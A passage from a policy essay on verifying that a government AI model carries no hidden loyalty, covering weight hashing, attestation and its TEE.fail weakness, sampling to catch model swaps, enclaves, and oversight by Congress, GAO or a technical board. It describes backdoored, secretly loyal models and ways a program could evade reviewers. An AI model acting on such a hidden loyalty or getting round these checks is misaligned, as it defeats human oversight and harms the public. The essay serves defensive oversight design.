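Bucknall and colleagues compare the problem to the Volkswagen scandal. The company's cars carried software that recognized an official emissions test from clues such as speed and steering wheel position, and ran the pollution controls properly only during the test. A national AI program that wanted to swap models wouldn't need software to detect a test, because it knows when the reviewer is testing and controls the servers.

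The basic protection is a fingerprint of the weights called a cryptographic hash. Nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same hash. The reviewer hashes the model it examined and compares that hash with the deployed file's. The comparison should include the standing instructions that the program places before every conversation because, as Banerjee and Aarne point out, someone could hide a backdoor's trigger in them.

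A dishonest server could report the right hash while running the wrong weights. Measured startup makes this harder. As the server starts, each layer of software hashes the next one before handing over control. The processor signs the list of hashes with a secret key that its manufacturer built in. The reviewer then compares the list with hashes of software it has already inspected. The reviewer also supplies a new random number that the signed report must include, so the program can't reuse an old report.

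All of this depends on the key staying secret. SecurityWeek describes an attack called TEE.fail, in which researchers from Purdue and Georgia Tech extracted such keys by placing a device between a server's processor and its memory. The attack requires physical access to the machine, which gives some protection to a company renting servers from a reputable cloud provider, but a national program would have that access because it would own the building. The reviewer would therefore need the right to inspect the servers without warning and put seals on them. Brundage and colleagues would also have auditors take some of the hardware apart to look for tampering.

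The reviewer can also check the model's real answers. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a system in which the provider records hashes of the model's intermediate calculations for each request. The checker later picks some requests and recomputes parts of them. The provider must record the hashes before it knows which requests the checker will pick, so it can't correct only those.

Suppose the program uses a different model for a random share *ρ* of requests, and every check of a swapped answer exposes the swap. The chance of catching at least one swap in *n* checks is 1 − (1 − *ρ*)ⁿ. If the program swaps 1% of answers, 300 checks give a 95% chance of catching a swap. If it swaps 0.1%, the reviewer needs about 3,000 checks for the same chance. But a program with a political purpose might swap the model only for the attorney general's office, which could account for very few requests.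 The reviewer should therefore sample each important office separately.

Without these records, comparing answers is much less reliable. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) concludes that no software-only method consistently catches a determined provider. Comparing answers can also lead to false accusations, because an honest provider may change its hardware or settings and slightly alter the answers. *CertClaim* (2026) reports that existing tests either flag honest providers after permitted changes or miss altered versions of the promised model. The program should declare its permitted configurations in advance, so that the reviewer can treat a difference they don't explain as possible evidence of an altered model.

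### When should the reviewer look again?

Hastings-Woodhouse proposes that a government project's technical teams report at regular intervals, perhaps quarterly, and whenever the model shows an ability on an agreed list. They would also report each time "effective compute", meaning computing power adjusted for better algorithms, grew by a set factor. At the time, OpenAI's safety framework used a factor of two, Anthropic's used four and Google DeepMind's used six.

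These triggers are sensible for dangerous abilities, which tend to grow with computing power, but poor for loyalty, which someone could add in an afternoon of retraining without making the model more capable. For loyalty, any change to the weights or standing instructions, however small, should count as a trigger.

A full review after every update would stop the program from working. After ordinary updates, the reviewer could instead do a quick check: record the new hash, read the data behind the change and repeat a fixed set of tests. A new base model would need a full review, as would a higher-stakes use, such as giving a model built for office work control over weapons. Brundage and colleagues suggest that every approval should list the conditions it depends on and lapse when they change. Under that rule, the program couldn't keep citing a clean report from before the change.

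### Where should the inspection happen?

If the tests run in the reviewer's own secure facility, the program can't easily watch them. It would have to recruit one of the reviewer's staff or tamper with the equipment, which is a real concern if the program's superiors also supply and certify that equipment. The program could still hand over an honest model as a decoy, but it couldn't change the copy afterwards, so the reviewer would have a fixed model to compare with the deployed one.

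Keeping a copy of the weights at a reviewer's facility would give a foreign state a second place to steal them from. RAND, a research institute, counted 38 ways to attack model weights in a 2024 study summarized in Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights*. The highest of the study's five security levels is meant to protect against attacks by the most capable states, and *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) begins to turn it into a standard for data centers. A reviewer's facility should meet the same standard as the program's. A deliberately slow connection to the outside is one useful precaution. A model with a trillion weights might fill two terabytes, which would take about six months to send over a link of one megabit per second.

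Having the reviewer work on the program's premises adds the least risk of theft, because it creates no second copy of the model. It also gives the program the most control, since the program can record every question and choose which model answers. The program could also search the computers the reviewer uses, as CIA staff once did when Senate investigators were working at an agency site.

METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack shows how much a reviewer depends on the host, even when relations are good. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI. The company set the dates they could examine and had the right to remove non-public information from their report. They had no direct access to its data systems and couldn't query the main model involved, which OpenAI had also closed to its own researchers. OpenAI first gave them about 285 transcripts, selected by searching for signs of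 the intrusion. After the investigators pointed out gaps, it supplied an overlapping set of 1,196 from a broader search, which a hostile host would have withheld. The investigators then revised their findings substantially. The Decoder reports that METR now wants outside investigators to be able to run the models involved and analyze the training data.

A jointly controlled enclave is a server meant to protect both sides. Its chips encrypt everything in memory, so its owner normally can't read what is inside. The program loads its model and the reviewer loads its tests. The server runs only code that both have approved, and the weights never leave the server. Either side can hide parts of its code, and software then confirms that the hidden parts use only approved functions that can't send data elsewhere.

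*Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) reports the first trial on a proprietary model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. AVERI, a nonprofit that works on AI auditing, tested the model with confidential prompts on subjects such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, without seeing the model's weights or showing Google the prompts. An earlier trial, described in *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025), used a public model and public data, so neither side had anything to keep secret.

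The Gemini trial still required a lot of trust in Google. AVERI couldn't inspect all the code that ran the model, and Google's own services signed and verified the startup report. The trial used a single chip and tested the model's answers, whereas a search for hidden loyalties would need many chips and permission to retrain. The party hosting an enclave can also switch it off, and the protection fails if the host and the chipmaker collude. A government can pressure a chipmaker in ways an ordinary company can't. If the enclave were in a program building, the government would also have physical access to the hardware, which is all that TEE.fail requires.

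The reviewer's own facility is the best place to look for a hidden loyalty, provided it is as secure as the program's. If it isn't, the program and the reviewer could use an enclave in a third party's building. Bucknall and colleagues suggest a neutral intermediary along these lines, though both sides would have to trust it. The reviewer would still visit the program's premises to interview staff and inspect servers, but shouldn't have to run its most revealing tests there.

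### Would more reviewers mean more leaks?

How much a reviewer can safely be given depends on what could leak. RAND distinguishes a model's weights, which a program can keep in one place and guard, from the know-how behind them, which is spread across code, documents and people's memories. A reviewer at a terminal with a slow outside link has little chance of stealing a two-terabyte file of weights, but could easily remember a training technique.

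But the program's own employees know those tricks too. If 1,000 people already work there, 14 reviewers add 1.4% to the number who could talk. That figure slightly understates the added risk, because a reviewer asks about the whole system while an engineer may know only one part. Having one reviewer read the data and another examine the servers would reduce the risk. Brundage and colleagues mention this practice, but here it could leave two reviewers each seeing half of a plot without recognizing it.

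The objection is much stronger against making a second copy of the model than against review itself. It is a good reason to use an enclave if the reviewer's building is poorly secured. An outsider who checks hashes and access logs also makes it harder for insiders to tamper with the model or copy it secretly.

### Could the reviewer shape the model?

The Foundation for American Innovation's warning about officials who test company models applies to outside reviewers too. Someone who knows a model well enough to find a hidden loyalty may know enough to plant one. The usual reply is to let reviewers read and copy the model but never change the version in use.

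Giving the reviewer a copy of the model works well against planting, because changing the copy doesn't change the deployed model. The program can also compare hashes as easily as the reviewer can. It should refuse to take any weights back from the reviewer, since a "repaired" version could contain a new loyalty that nobody notices.

However, a reviewer can do harm without writing anything. Bucknall and colleagues note that access to a model's internals makes it easier to search for inputs that cause bad behavior. A dishonest reviewer could find such an input, or discover the trigger for someone else's backdoor, and keep it for later. A copy without refusal training could also be a capable hacking assistant. The reviewer's copies should therefore run on isolated machines, with two people present for sensitive work. A third party should keep the logs, since giving them to the program would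 reveal the tests.

The reviewer's opinions can also influence the model. If it can't be used until the reviewer is satisfied, the program will train it to satisfy the reviewer. The no-writing rule doesn't prevent this. It would help to publish the criteria in advance, keep the test questions secret, and limit findings to undisclosed aims. A reviewer could then report that the model favors the vice president but couldn't demand that it favor someone else. Some influence would remain, because deciding what counts as an undisclosed aim requires judgment.

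### An illustrative review

As an illustration, suppose the model has a trillion weights and was trained on 20 trillion tokens, or word fragments, of text. The reviewer has 14 staff for 50 working days (70 calendar days) and a cluster of 128 AI chips that runs day and night for 50 of those 70 days. This provides 128 × 24 × 50 = 153,600 chip-hours, which the team might divide as follows.

| Work | Staff | Chip-hours |
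|---|---:|---:|
| Match the copy to the deployed model and check the list of models | 3 | 5,000 |
| Search the training data and code | 3 | 31,000 |
| Question the model and study its internals | 3 | 46,000 |
| Retrain copies | 2 | 21,500 |
| Interview staff and analyze usage logs | 2 | 10,000 |
| Lead the review and keep computing time in reserve | 1 | 40,000 |

Searching the training data would take less compute than it sounds, about 31,000 chip-hours. An AI model needs about two arithmetic operations per weight to read each token, so a small model with a billion weights would need 2 × 10⁹ × 2 × 10¹³ = 4 × 10²² operations to read all 20 trillion tokens. At 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second on each chip, that is about 28,000 chip-hours. The other 3,000 would let a model 100 times larger reread the 20 billion tokens from the later stages of training, where an insider could most easily add a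 loyalty.

For the retraining, the team lists the president, the program's director and 12 other possible beneficiaries. For each one, it tries three settings of restricted retraining on both the finished model and an early checkpoint, which makes 84 runs. If each run occupies the whole cluster for two hours, all 84 take about 21,500 chip-hours. Meanwhile, the matching team recomputes 3,000 answers from randomly chosen requests, plus a separate sample from each sensitive office.

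At an assumed $3 per chip-hour and $1,500 per staff member per day, the review costs about $1.5 million, excluding the secure building. Brundage and colleagues estimate $1 million or more for an audit at their second level and several million a year for the highest two, though they stress how uncertain these figures are. The computing budget may be too low, since METR used about $400,000 of API credits in only six days, at OpenAI's expense.

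The timetable is easier to disrupt than the budget. METR's six days on site stretched from July 29 to August 16 because the investigators had to go back for more data and experiments. A national program could use up most of a 50-day review by delivering files slowly, so the 50 days should start only when the reviewer confirms everything on the list has arrived.

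## Could congressional committees with technical staff do it?

Congress could easily pay for a review like the one in that illustration. It also has an advantage over every executive branch agency, because the president can't dismiss its members or their staff. But members of Congress mostly learn about secret programs from briefings, and nobody can find a hidden loyalty that way.

### What Congress can already see

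Federal law requires the president to keep the House and Senate intelligence committees "fully and currently informed" of intelligence activities, including illegal ones and significant ones still being planned. This ought to cover a secret national model run by an intelligence agency, but in practice each agency decides which activities are significant enough to report, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Covert Action and Clandestine Activities of the Intelligence Community* (2023). The law also requires only that the committees be informed, so a program could send them an accurate description of its model without giving them access to the weights or the training data.

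Presidents sometimes tell only a few members of Congress about the most sensitive matters. When the president approves a covert action, meaning a secret operation to influence events abroad, he or she can limit the notice to the "Gang of Eight": the four party leaders in Congress and the top two members of each intelligence committee. After 180 days, the president must give the full committees access to the notice or explain why not. Training a model isn't a covert action, but the Congressional Research Service notes that presidents also use these limited notices for other very sensitive intelligence work, although no statute provides for that.

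When only eight members of Congress hear a briefing, they can't do much with it. Senator Jay Rockefeller, then the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, learned about the NSA's warrantless surveillance in such a briefing in 2003. He wrote to Vice President Cheney by hand that he was "neither a technician nor an attorney" and couldn't consult his staff, so he couldn't evaluate the program. A similar briefing on a national model would leave most members equally unable to evaluate it.

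If the Pentagon ran the model as a special access program, it would have to notify the armed services and appropriations committees. It can't start such a program until 30 days after notifying them, according to PolicyRisk's *Title 10, §119*, though the secretary of defense can restrict the details to the committees' leaders. A parallel law for the agency that builds nuclear weapons, published by GovInfo, also lets the agency's head waive the 30-day wait. Members of other committees need the Pentagon's agreement to see any of these programs, according to Air Force guidance quoted by the Federation of American Scientists, a nonprofit that follows government secrecy.

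Which committees oversee the program depends on which agency runs it. The Congressional Research Service describes a long-running complaint that the military labels some secret operations as preparation for future combat, which keeps them away from the intelligence committees. A program's leaders could likewise choose the agency whose committee would scrutinize it least.

An engineer who wanted to warn Congress would also be taking a risk. Aftergood (2011) reported that new Air Force rules made it "strictly forbidden" for employees or contractors to give Congress special access material without approval from a Pentagon office. But a 1996 law requires certain secrecy agreements for intelligence work to allow disclosures to Congress (GovInfo). The engineer might have a good legal defense, but would probably need a lawyer with a clearance to find out.

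Few congressional aides could help review the model. POGO's *Primer on Congressional Staff Clearances* (2020) recounts how Senator Chris Murphy proposed giving each senator who oversees sensitive programs one personal aide with a top-level clearance, then withdrew the idea. In 2021, the Senate allowed every senator one such aide, but a clearance alone doesn't get an aide into a special access program.

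Professional auditors at the Government Accountability Office (GAO) examine federal agencies for Congress, but intelligence is the main gap in GAO's powers. It can sue most agencies that withhold records, but not over activities that the president has designated as foreign intelligence or counterintelligence. The CIA can account for some of its spending with only its director's signature. In 1988 the Justice Department argued that GAO could not review intelligence activities at all because overseeing them was the intelligence committees' role. Under a 2011 directive, intelligence agencies had to cooperate more with GAO but could still withhold information about their core work.

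Congress hasn't always used the access it had. In 2008 the head of GAO told senators that GAO still had office space at the NSA but left it empty because nobody in Congress was asking for work there.

### The committee that watched the atom

Congress once had much better access to a secret technology. The 1946 act that put nuclear energy and weapons under a civilian Atomic Energy Commission also created the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy to oversee it. The committee had nine senators and nine representatives, and no more than five members from each chamber could belong to the same party. It lasted until 1977. The Congressional Research Service's *9/11 Commission Recommendations*, a 2004 history of the committee, reports that scholars considered it perhaps the most powerful in the history of Congress.

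The act required the commission to keep the committee "fully and currently informed". In 1954 Congress extended this duty to the Defense Department's atomic work and ordered every other agency to supply any atomic information the committee requested. The committee could hire technicians, set their salaries, and use the commission's facilities and staff. It employed about 20 people, while the law limited most committees to four professionals and six clerks.

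These powers kept the joint committee informed. Senator Stuart Symington served on the Armed Services Committee for 18 years without learning how many atomic weapons the military had or where it kept them. He found out only after he joined the joint committee in 1971. The joint committee also insisted on seeing decisions before the commission made them. From 1951, certain actions had to wait 30 days while the committee considered them, and Congress could block them.

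The committee was willing to fight for information. Lewis Strauss, who chaired the commission under Eisenhower, withheld some material because he thought sharing it would compromise his private advice to the president. Committee members fought him for years, and in 1958 he declined another term. The senators on the committee confirmed his successor only after the nominee assured them he shared their view of how to run the commission.

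However, the committee was fairly passive for its first three years. A national program might train several generations of models in that time.

The committee's weakness was that nearly all its members wanted more nuclear power. According to Power Magazine's *Too Dumb to Meter, Part 3*, when members were angry with the commission, it was usually because they thought it was moving too slowly. Staff also moved between the committee and the commission. James Ramey, for example, worked for the commission, became the committee's executive director in 1956, and returned to the commission in the 1960s as a commissioner. Symington was shocked by how much influence Admiral Hyman Rickover, who ran the Navy's nuclear program, had over the people meant to oversee him.

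Few outsiders could correct the committee, because it had exclusive access to much of the information. Other members of Congress generally followed its lead. In 1974 Symington sponsored a bill requiring it to report to both chambers every year. According to the White House's *Enrolled Bill S. 3802* (1974), members could present these reports in open session as far as possible. By then critics were attacking the commission for both promoting nuclear power and regulating its safety, and Congress abolished it that year. In 1976 the advocacy group Common Cause called the committee a "huckster for the nuclear power industry". Congress abolished the committee the following August.

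A modern committee could easily become just as close to the program it oversees. Its members would probably want America's model to be better than China's, and the program's director would be the person best able to tell them how. The atomic committee often sided with the commission against the White House, so a similar committee might be willing to expose a model that was loyal to the president. It would be much less likely to suspect the director, whom Forethought considers the likelier culprit.

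The atomic committee's strength came from more than its right to be "fully and currently informed", which the intelligence committees now have too. It also had its own experts, exclusive control of its subject, and members willing to quarrel with the executive. A new law could supply the experts, and it should explicitly give them the weights, the training records, and the right to test copies of the model. It should also bar committee staff from taking jobs in the program for several years.

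### What happened on the CIA's computers

In March 2009 the Senate Intelligence Committee voted 14 to 1 to study the CIA's detention and interrogation of terrorism suspects. The CIA would not send its records to the Senate, so committee staff read them in a building the CIA had leased in northern Virginia, on computers the CIA supplied. The two sides agreed that the staff would have their own section of the network, which CIA employees would enter only for maintenance. CIA contractors checked each document before releasing it, and eventually delivered more than six million pages without an index.

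In 2010 the staff noticed that documents they had already seen were missing. CIA personnel had removed about 870 in February and about 50 more in May, according to a 2014 Senate speech by the committee's chair, Dianne Feinstein. The CIA first denied removing them, then blamed its contractors, then said that the White House had ordered it. The White House denied giving the order, and the CIA apologized.

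The same year, the staff found an internal CIA review of the detention records, later called the Panetta Review after the agency's director at the time. In 2013 the CIA disputed much of the committee's finished report, although Feinstein said the agency's own review had reached some of the same conclusions. The staff had taken a printed part of the review back to a safe in the Senate.

CIA employees suspected that the staff had obtained the review improperly, so they searched the committee's side of the network. The CIA's acting general counsel also referred the Senate staff to the Justice Department for possible prosecution. He had been a lawyer for the unit that ran the detention program, and the committee's report named him more than 1,600 times.

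When Feinstein made the dispute public in March 2014, CIA director John Brennan denied that the agency had hacked the Senate's computers. In July, the CIA's inspector general found that five employees, two lawyers and three technicians, had improperly accessed the committee's files or caused others to do so. Even after Brennan ordered a halt, CIA security staff had searched the committee staff's emails on the network and read some of them. The inspector general also found that the criminal referral relied on inaccurate information and that the three technicians had shown a "lack of candor" when questioned. Brennan apologized to the committee's leaders.

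Nobody was punished. The Justice Department declined to prosecute either side, and a board Brennan had set up recommended against disciplining anyone, partly because the two sides had never agreed on clear rules for the network. The committee published a summary of about 500 pages in December 2014, more than five years after starting work and after months of arguing with the CIA and the White House about what to black out. The full report, about 6,700 pages long, stayed secret.

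Congress can complete a hostile investigation of a secret program, but the people running the program can spy on the investigators, slow them down and threaten them with prosecution. A review of a national model would be easier to sabotage. The Senate staff noticed the missing documents because they had already read some of them. If the CIA had been removing a few hundred poisoned documents from a training set, probably nobody would have noticed. Congressional reviewers would need their own computers and a fingerprint of every file, taken on the day the program finished collecting it. They would also need a written agreement, backed by criminal penalties, that the program's staff would not search their work.

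### Why Congress can't simply veto a deployment

If congressional reviewers found a secret loyalty in the model, no committee could order the program to stop using it. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy once had the power to block executive branch decisions, but that power would no longer be constitutional because the Supreme Court struck down the legislative veto in INS v. Chadha (1983).

Jagdish Chadha had overstayed his visa, and immigration officials decided to let him stay in the United States. The House of Representatives overruled them by passing a resolution on its own, as immigration law then allowed. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court held that Congress can change people's legal rights and duties only by passing a measure through both chambers and sending it to the president to sign or veto. A committee's vote against a deployment would meet neither requirement.

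Congress could have GAO test a model and report that it had failed, but it couldn't give GAO the power to approve or forbid the model's use. A 1985 deficit-reduction law told the comptroller general, who runs GAO, to work out spending cuts that the president then had to make. The Supreme Court struck down this arrangement in *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986) because Congress can remove the comptroller general from office. The Court reasoned that an official whom Congress can remove is under its control, and that Congress may not carry out the laws it writes.

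Congress keeps three other powers, including the power to inspect, because the courts treat investigation as part of making laws. But its subpoenas are hard to enforce against officials. The Justice Department decides whether to prosecute an official who defies one, and civil lawsuits can take years.

Congress can also make what it learns public. The Constitution protects members from prosecution for what they say in debate, so a senator could describe a model's secret loyalty on the Senate floor. The Senate Intelligence Committee can vote to release secrets, and if the president objects within five days, the full Senate can decide. These powers matter most if the model is loyal to a person, because the loyalty is much less useful once everyone knows about it.

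Its third power is to withhold money. Either chamber can block the program's next budget without the president's permission. But this works much better against training a model than against using one. Training requires huge upfront spending, while running the finished model for one important office costs very little, so the program could continue for months with money it already had. A law that banned the model immediately would need the president's signature or a two-thirds vote in both chambers.

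The best time for Congress to act is therefore before a model exists. In one of the annual defense bills, it could include a waiting period, like the 30-day notice for special access programs, that barred deployment until the reviewers had reported. *Chadha* doesn't forbid this, because the delay would come from a law the president had signed rather than from a later committee vote. The reviewers would have time to publish a warning, but they still couldn't block deployment.

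### Who would do the technical work?

The political conditions for a new oversight body are better than they were a year ago. Democrats won both chambers in the November 2026 elections, so from January a Republican president will face a Congress with good reason to examine his programs. Senator John Hickenlooper (2026) proposed a Senate select committee on AI in a letter on November 19, with the "power and resources" to follow the technology. Senator Chris Van Hollen, who is running to lead the Senate Democrats, replied with a plan for a bipartisan joint committee (Giella, 2026, *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan in Chuck Schumer Senate Majority Leader battle*). The Center for American Progress, a think tank, also calls for a joint committee in *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI* (2026), citing the danger of AI systems that automate AI research.

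These proposals are mostly about AI companies, but a joint committee could cover a national model too. It would have two advantages over a committee of the Senate alone. A program couldn't easily avoid it by moving from the Pentagon to an intelligence agency, and Congress could create it by statute, as it did the atomic committee. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Atomic Energy Commission might have ignored a duty to inform the committee if it had appeared only in a congressional resolution. But the president would have to sign the statute, or Congress would have to override a veto.

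A committee also needs people who can retrain a model and search trillions of words of data, and its staff turn over with elections. The Foundation for American Innovation would address this with a permanent evaluator, either in GAO or in a new body outside the executive branch. In another version of this proposal, Dillingham, Pimpale and Bowman suggest reviving the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which advised Congress on science from the early 1970s until 1995. In both versions, the evaluator would have a legal right to test the models that government uses and would report to Congress and, where possible, the public.

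GAO already has cleared staff, and it has had a dedicated technology team since 2019. The president can't dismiss its comptroller general, who serves a 15-year term, but nominates each new one, usually from a list that congressional leaders recommend. GAO would also need a new law to close the gap in its powers over intelligence. Without one, an agency could keep GAO from reviewing the model by calling it an intelligence activity. Hickok (2026) points out in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* that President Trump's June order on frontier models gives GAO no role and requires no unclassified summary for Congress.

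OTA was closer to what a model review needs. A board of six senators and six representatives, divided equally between the parties, chose its projects, and the president couldn't fire its staff. It also had experience assessing secret weapons technology. In 1988 it reported on the Strategic Defense Initiative, Reagan's planned shield against nuclear missiles, and warned of a significant chance that the system's software would fail catastrophically the first time it was used in war. The public version left out several chapters after a long argument with the Pentagon over what was secret.

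In 1995 a new Republican majority stopped funding the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) to save about $22 million a year. Congress never repealed the law that created OTA, so it could reopen the office, or close it again, with a single line in a budget. The illustrative review is estimated to cost $1.5 million, so OTA's old budget would pay for about 14 reviews a year, not counting the cost of a secure building.

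GAO seems a better place for this review than a small office, mainly because it audits the whole government and so would be harder to abolish after an embarrassing finding. A board evenly divided between the parties, like OTA's, should decide which models GAO's staff examine.

### Could the model report itself?

Forethought suggests that agencies keep comprehensive logs of how officials use AI, and that software automatically flag suspicious behavior to a congressional committee or a court. The software might flag a model that advised an official to delete records or treated one politician's enemies as security threats.

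Flagging logged conversations has one big advantage over testing a model in advance, which is that the reviewer doesn't have to guess what triggers the hidden behavior, because real use will eventually trigger it. Once a conversation triggered Lamerton and Roger's secretly loyal models, they usually responded in ways that would have alarmed anyone reading. But the harm might already have happened by then. Flagging would also tend to miss a model that left out evidence against the side it favored, since nothing unusual would appear in the log.

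Whether anyone read the flags would depend on the number of false alarms. Suppose officials have a million conversations a day with the model. If the software wrongly flags one in 10,000, it sends the committee 100 false alarms a day, which 20 staff could investigate. If it wrongly flags one in 100, it sends 10,000 a day, and the staff will soon stop investigating them.

*Strengthening democratic oversight in national security* (OpenAI, 2026) similarly argues that small teams can't review fast AI systems by hand. OpenAI promised $5 million in training, technical support and credits to help oversight bodies use AI. The offer is useful, but OpenAI also sells AI to the government, and a committee shouldn't rely on a model's developer for the tool that checks that model. The committee, not the program, should also control the flagging software and receive the flags directly.

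### Leaks, expertise and party loyalty

Presidents often say that Congress leaks secrets, and it sometimes does. In 2018 James Wolfe, the Senate Intelligence Committee's longtime head of security, pleaded guilty to lying to the FBI about his contacts with reporters, although prosecutors didn't charge him with disclosing secrets. *Protection of Classified Information by Congress* (Congressional Research Service, 2011) explains that the two chambers also have separate manuals and offices for protecting secrets. A joint review would need one set of rules, at least as strict as the program's.

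But executive officials leak too, and members of Congress would have no reason to handle the weights. A few technical staff could examine the model in a secure facility and give members only their findings. A leaked finding might embarrass the program's officials or reveal a weakness to a foreign government, but it wouldn't let anyone run the model.

Hiring experts is a harder problem. The Brennan Center reports that Congress and its support agencies have lost a substantial share of their staff over several decades, mainly because Congress cut its own budget. People who can audit frontier models can earn far more at the companies that build them. The atomic committee set its own salaries, and a modern evaluator would need the same freedom. It could also borrow researchers from universities for a year or two, though their clearances might take almost as long.

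Party loyalty is the most serious weakness because it can defeat the main advantage of congressional review, which is that the president can't dismiss the reviewers. A committee chair from the president's party can still tell them to look at something else. The CIA study began with near-unanimous support, but Republicans withdrew within months, and the committee approved the report in 2012 by nine votes to six. When control of the Senate changed in 2015, the new chair asked the executive branch to return its copies of the full report, which would have made the report harder for agencies to consult.

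Publication can also be partisan. In 2018 the Republican majority on the House Intelligence Committee used the committee's power to release secrets when it published a memo attacking the FBI's surveillance of a former Trump campaign adviser. It initially refused to release the Democrats' reply. A report that a model was loyal to the president would provoke at least as much suspicion, and few voters could check the technical evidence.

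Congress would probably review a national model with determination when the president's opponents control Congress, but poorly when the president's allies do. The law could reduce the difference by letting the senior member of either party order an inspection and see its full results. The president's party could still outvote the minority on how to respond to a bad result, but it couldn't prevent the minority from learning about it.

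## Could an independent technical board do it?

A board of experts would avoid some weaknesses of congressional review. Its members would know how to test a model, and a single election wouldn't replace them all. Congress could also authorize a board inside the executive branch to refuse permission for a model's use, a power it can't give its own committees. The drawback is that the president would normally choose the members.

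The United States already has a similar board for its nuclear weapons plants, though that board can't refuse permission for anything. Congress created it in 1988 and gave it strong rights of access. By late 2026 four of its five seats were empty, and the Energy Department was withholding information that the board's staff had received for years.

### Checkpoints, safety cases and a vote

The most detailed published design for an AI board is part of Hastings-Woodhouse's proposals for a single government project to build artificial general intelligence (AI that matches or exceeds people at every kind of mental work). Congress would pass a law creating a civilian-led board of technical experts. Its members would have the same access to data centers, information and staff as the on-site contractors, and they could order the technical teams to report to them.

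The project would need the board's approval before pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns from an enormous amount of text. It would need approval again before the later training that turns the model into an assistant, and again before its own staff used the model, for example for AI research. After that, it would need approval each time it wanted to give the model new permissions, such as access to another computer system.

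At each checkpoint the technical teams would present a safety case, which is a structured argument from evidence that a system is safe in a particular setting. If they couldn't make the case, the project would stop, even if only because nobody yet knows how to show that such a model is safe. Hastings-Woodhouse compares this to reactor licensing, in which designers must show that a large core meltdown is expected less than once in 10,000 years. The board would set similar limits for AI. Hastings-Woodhouse admits that nobody could yet write a full safety case for models much more advanced than those of 2025, and that the project would probably have to pause.

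Passing a checkpoint would take a supermajority of the board. A simple majority would be enough for minor, reversible decisions, such as approving a new test.

### What the board would need to find a secret loyalty

Hastings-Woodhouse designed the board to prevent accidents and misuse, and explicitly excludes concentration of power from the proposal. Several parts of the design would need to change before the board could check whether a model was secretly loyal to someone.

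The biggest problem is that the program's own teams write the safety case. Engineers usually want to know about an accidental danger, since they would be among the first to suffer, but someone who has planted a loyalty in the model wants the board to miss it. The board would therefore need its own staff, and its own copy of the weights and training data, to test the program's claims, chiefly that the model has no undisclosed aims and is the same one officials will use.

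The reactor comparison also doesn't hold here, because engineers can estimate how often a pump fails, but nobody can calculate how often a program director will plant a well-hidden loyalty in a model. A safety case could include which tests the model passed and how often those tests catch planted objectives, but not a reliable estimate of the remaining risk.

In this design, the board's main powers are over training larger models and using them for research inside the project. A secret loyalty would do most of its harm later, when a general or a cabinet secretary starts relying on the model, so the law should add a checkpoint before anyone outside the program uses it. The checkpoint after pretraining would also be useful, because the board could keep a copy of the model from before the riskier later stages.

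Hastings-Woodhouse would limit the board, as far as possible, to technical safety and leave strategic uses of AI to others. This keeps unelected engineers out of policy, but a program's lawyers could argue that whom a model favors is a strategic question. The law should explicitly include undisclosed aims in the board's remit. It should also change who hears about problems first. The current design sends reports of dangerous abilities to nominated executive branch officials as well as the board, so a report that a model was loyal to one of those officials would warn the suspect.

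### The board that watches the weapons plants

Hastings-Woodhouse's main model for appointing members is the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (DNFSB), which oversees the plants and laboratories that make and maintain American nuclear weapons. During the Cold War the government shielded these sites from outside oversight to maximize production, and workers and people living nearby suffered serious harm, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Erosion of Independent Health and Safety Oversight* (2026).

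The president appoints the five members with the Senate's consent. All must be respected experts in nuclear safety, and no more than three may belong to the same party. The National Academy of Sciences keeps a list of qualified people to help the president choose.

According to GAO's *Nuclear Safety* (2020), the nuclear board can't make rules or impose penalties. It can send the energy secretary a formal recommendation, which the secretary must accept or reject in writing, with published reasons and a report to Congress. It can also legally require the secretary to provide reports.

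For example, the Energy Department rejected the board's 2019 recommendation on the safety of its tritium plants in South Carolina. The board couldn't force any repairs, so in 2023 it told the department to report every year on its improvements there. The department missed the April 2026 deadline without explanation.

### How the board lost its access and its members

By law, the department must give the board "prompt and unfettered access" to whatever facilities, people and information the board considers necessary. In May 2018 the department narrowed this access with Order 140.1, which told its staff and contractors how to deal with the board. The board's analysts estimated that the order could limit its oversight to 29% of the facilities it was supposed to watch (Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, 2018).

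Department officials said that the old instructions blurred the line between the department, which owns and regulates the plants, and the board, which only advises. Those instructions did credit the board with at least one power that the statute never gave it, to reject the department's plans for carrying out recommendations. But GAO found that the order restricted the board's access in ways that the statute didn't allow. The order also conflicted with the long practice of letting board staff attend certain safety meetings at Pantex, the Texas plant where workers assemble and take apart nuclear weapons.

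Congress sided with the board in December 2019, amending the law to confirm the board's authority and to clarify when the secretary may refuse access. The department replaced the order in June 2020. Congress later told the two agencies to put their working arrangements in writing, which they did in 2022. In July 2025 the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (2025) told Congress that the department hadn't denied it any information in the previous six months.

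The arrangement stopped working within a year. In an April letter to the energy secretary, the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (2026) described a growing number of unanswered requests since October 2025. On March 10, 2026, two senior department officials signed a memo asserting that the secretary could refuse the board access to matters outside its jurisdiction and could decide where that jurisdiction ended. The board replied that the law allows refusal only if the person asking lacks a clearance or doesn't need the access for his or her duties. Board officials had told GAO in 2020 that they feared the department might stretch the second condition, known as the need-to-know rule.

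By July the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board had told Congress about eight explicit denials and called its access problems "the most significant in its history". The department had refused to share its technical reviews of proposed exemptions from nuclear safety rules at Pantex because they were for internal use. It had also stopped helping with a review of electrical testers that workers use on nuclear explosives, saying it needed to work out whether the board had jurisdiction, and the board couldn't complete that review. In November, *Here's why a top safety watchdog can't get full access* (Neugeboren, 2026) reported that the board still lacked full access to the department's Nevada site.

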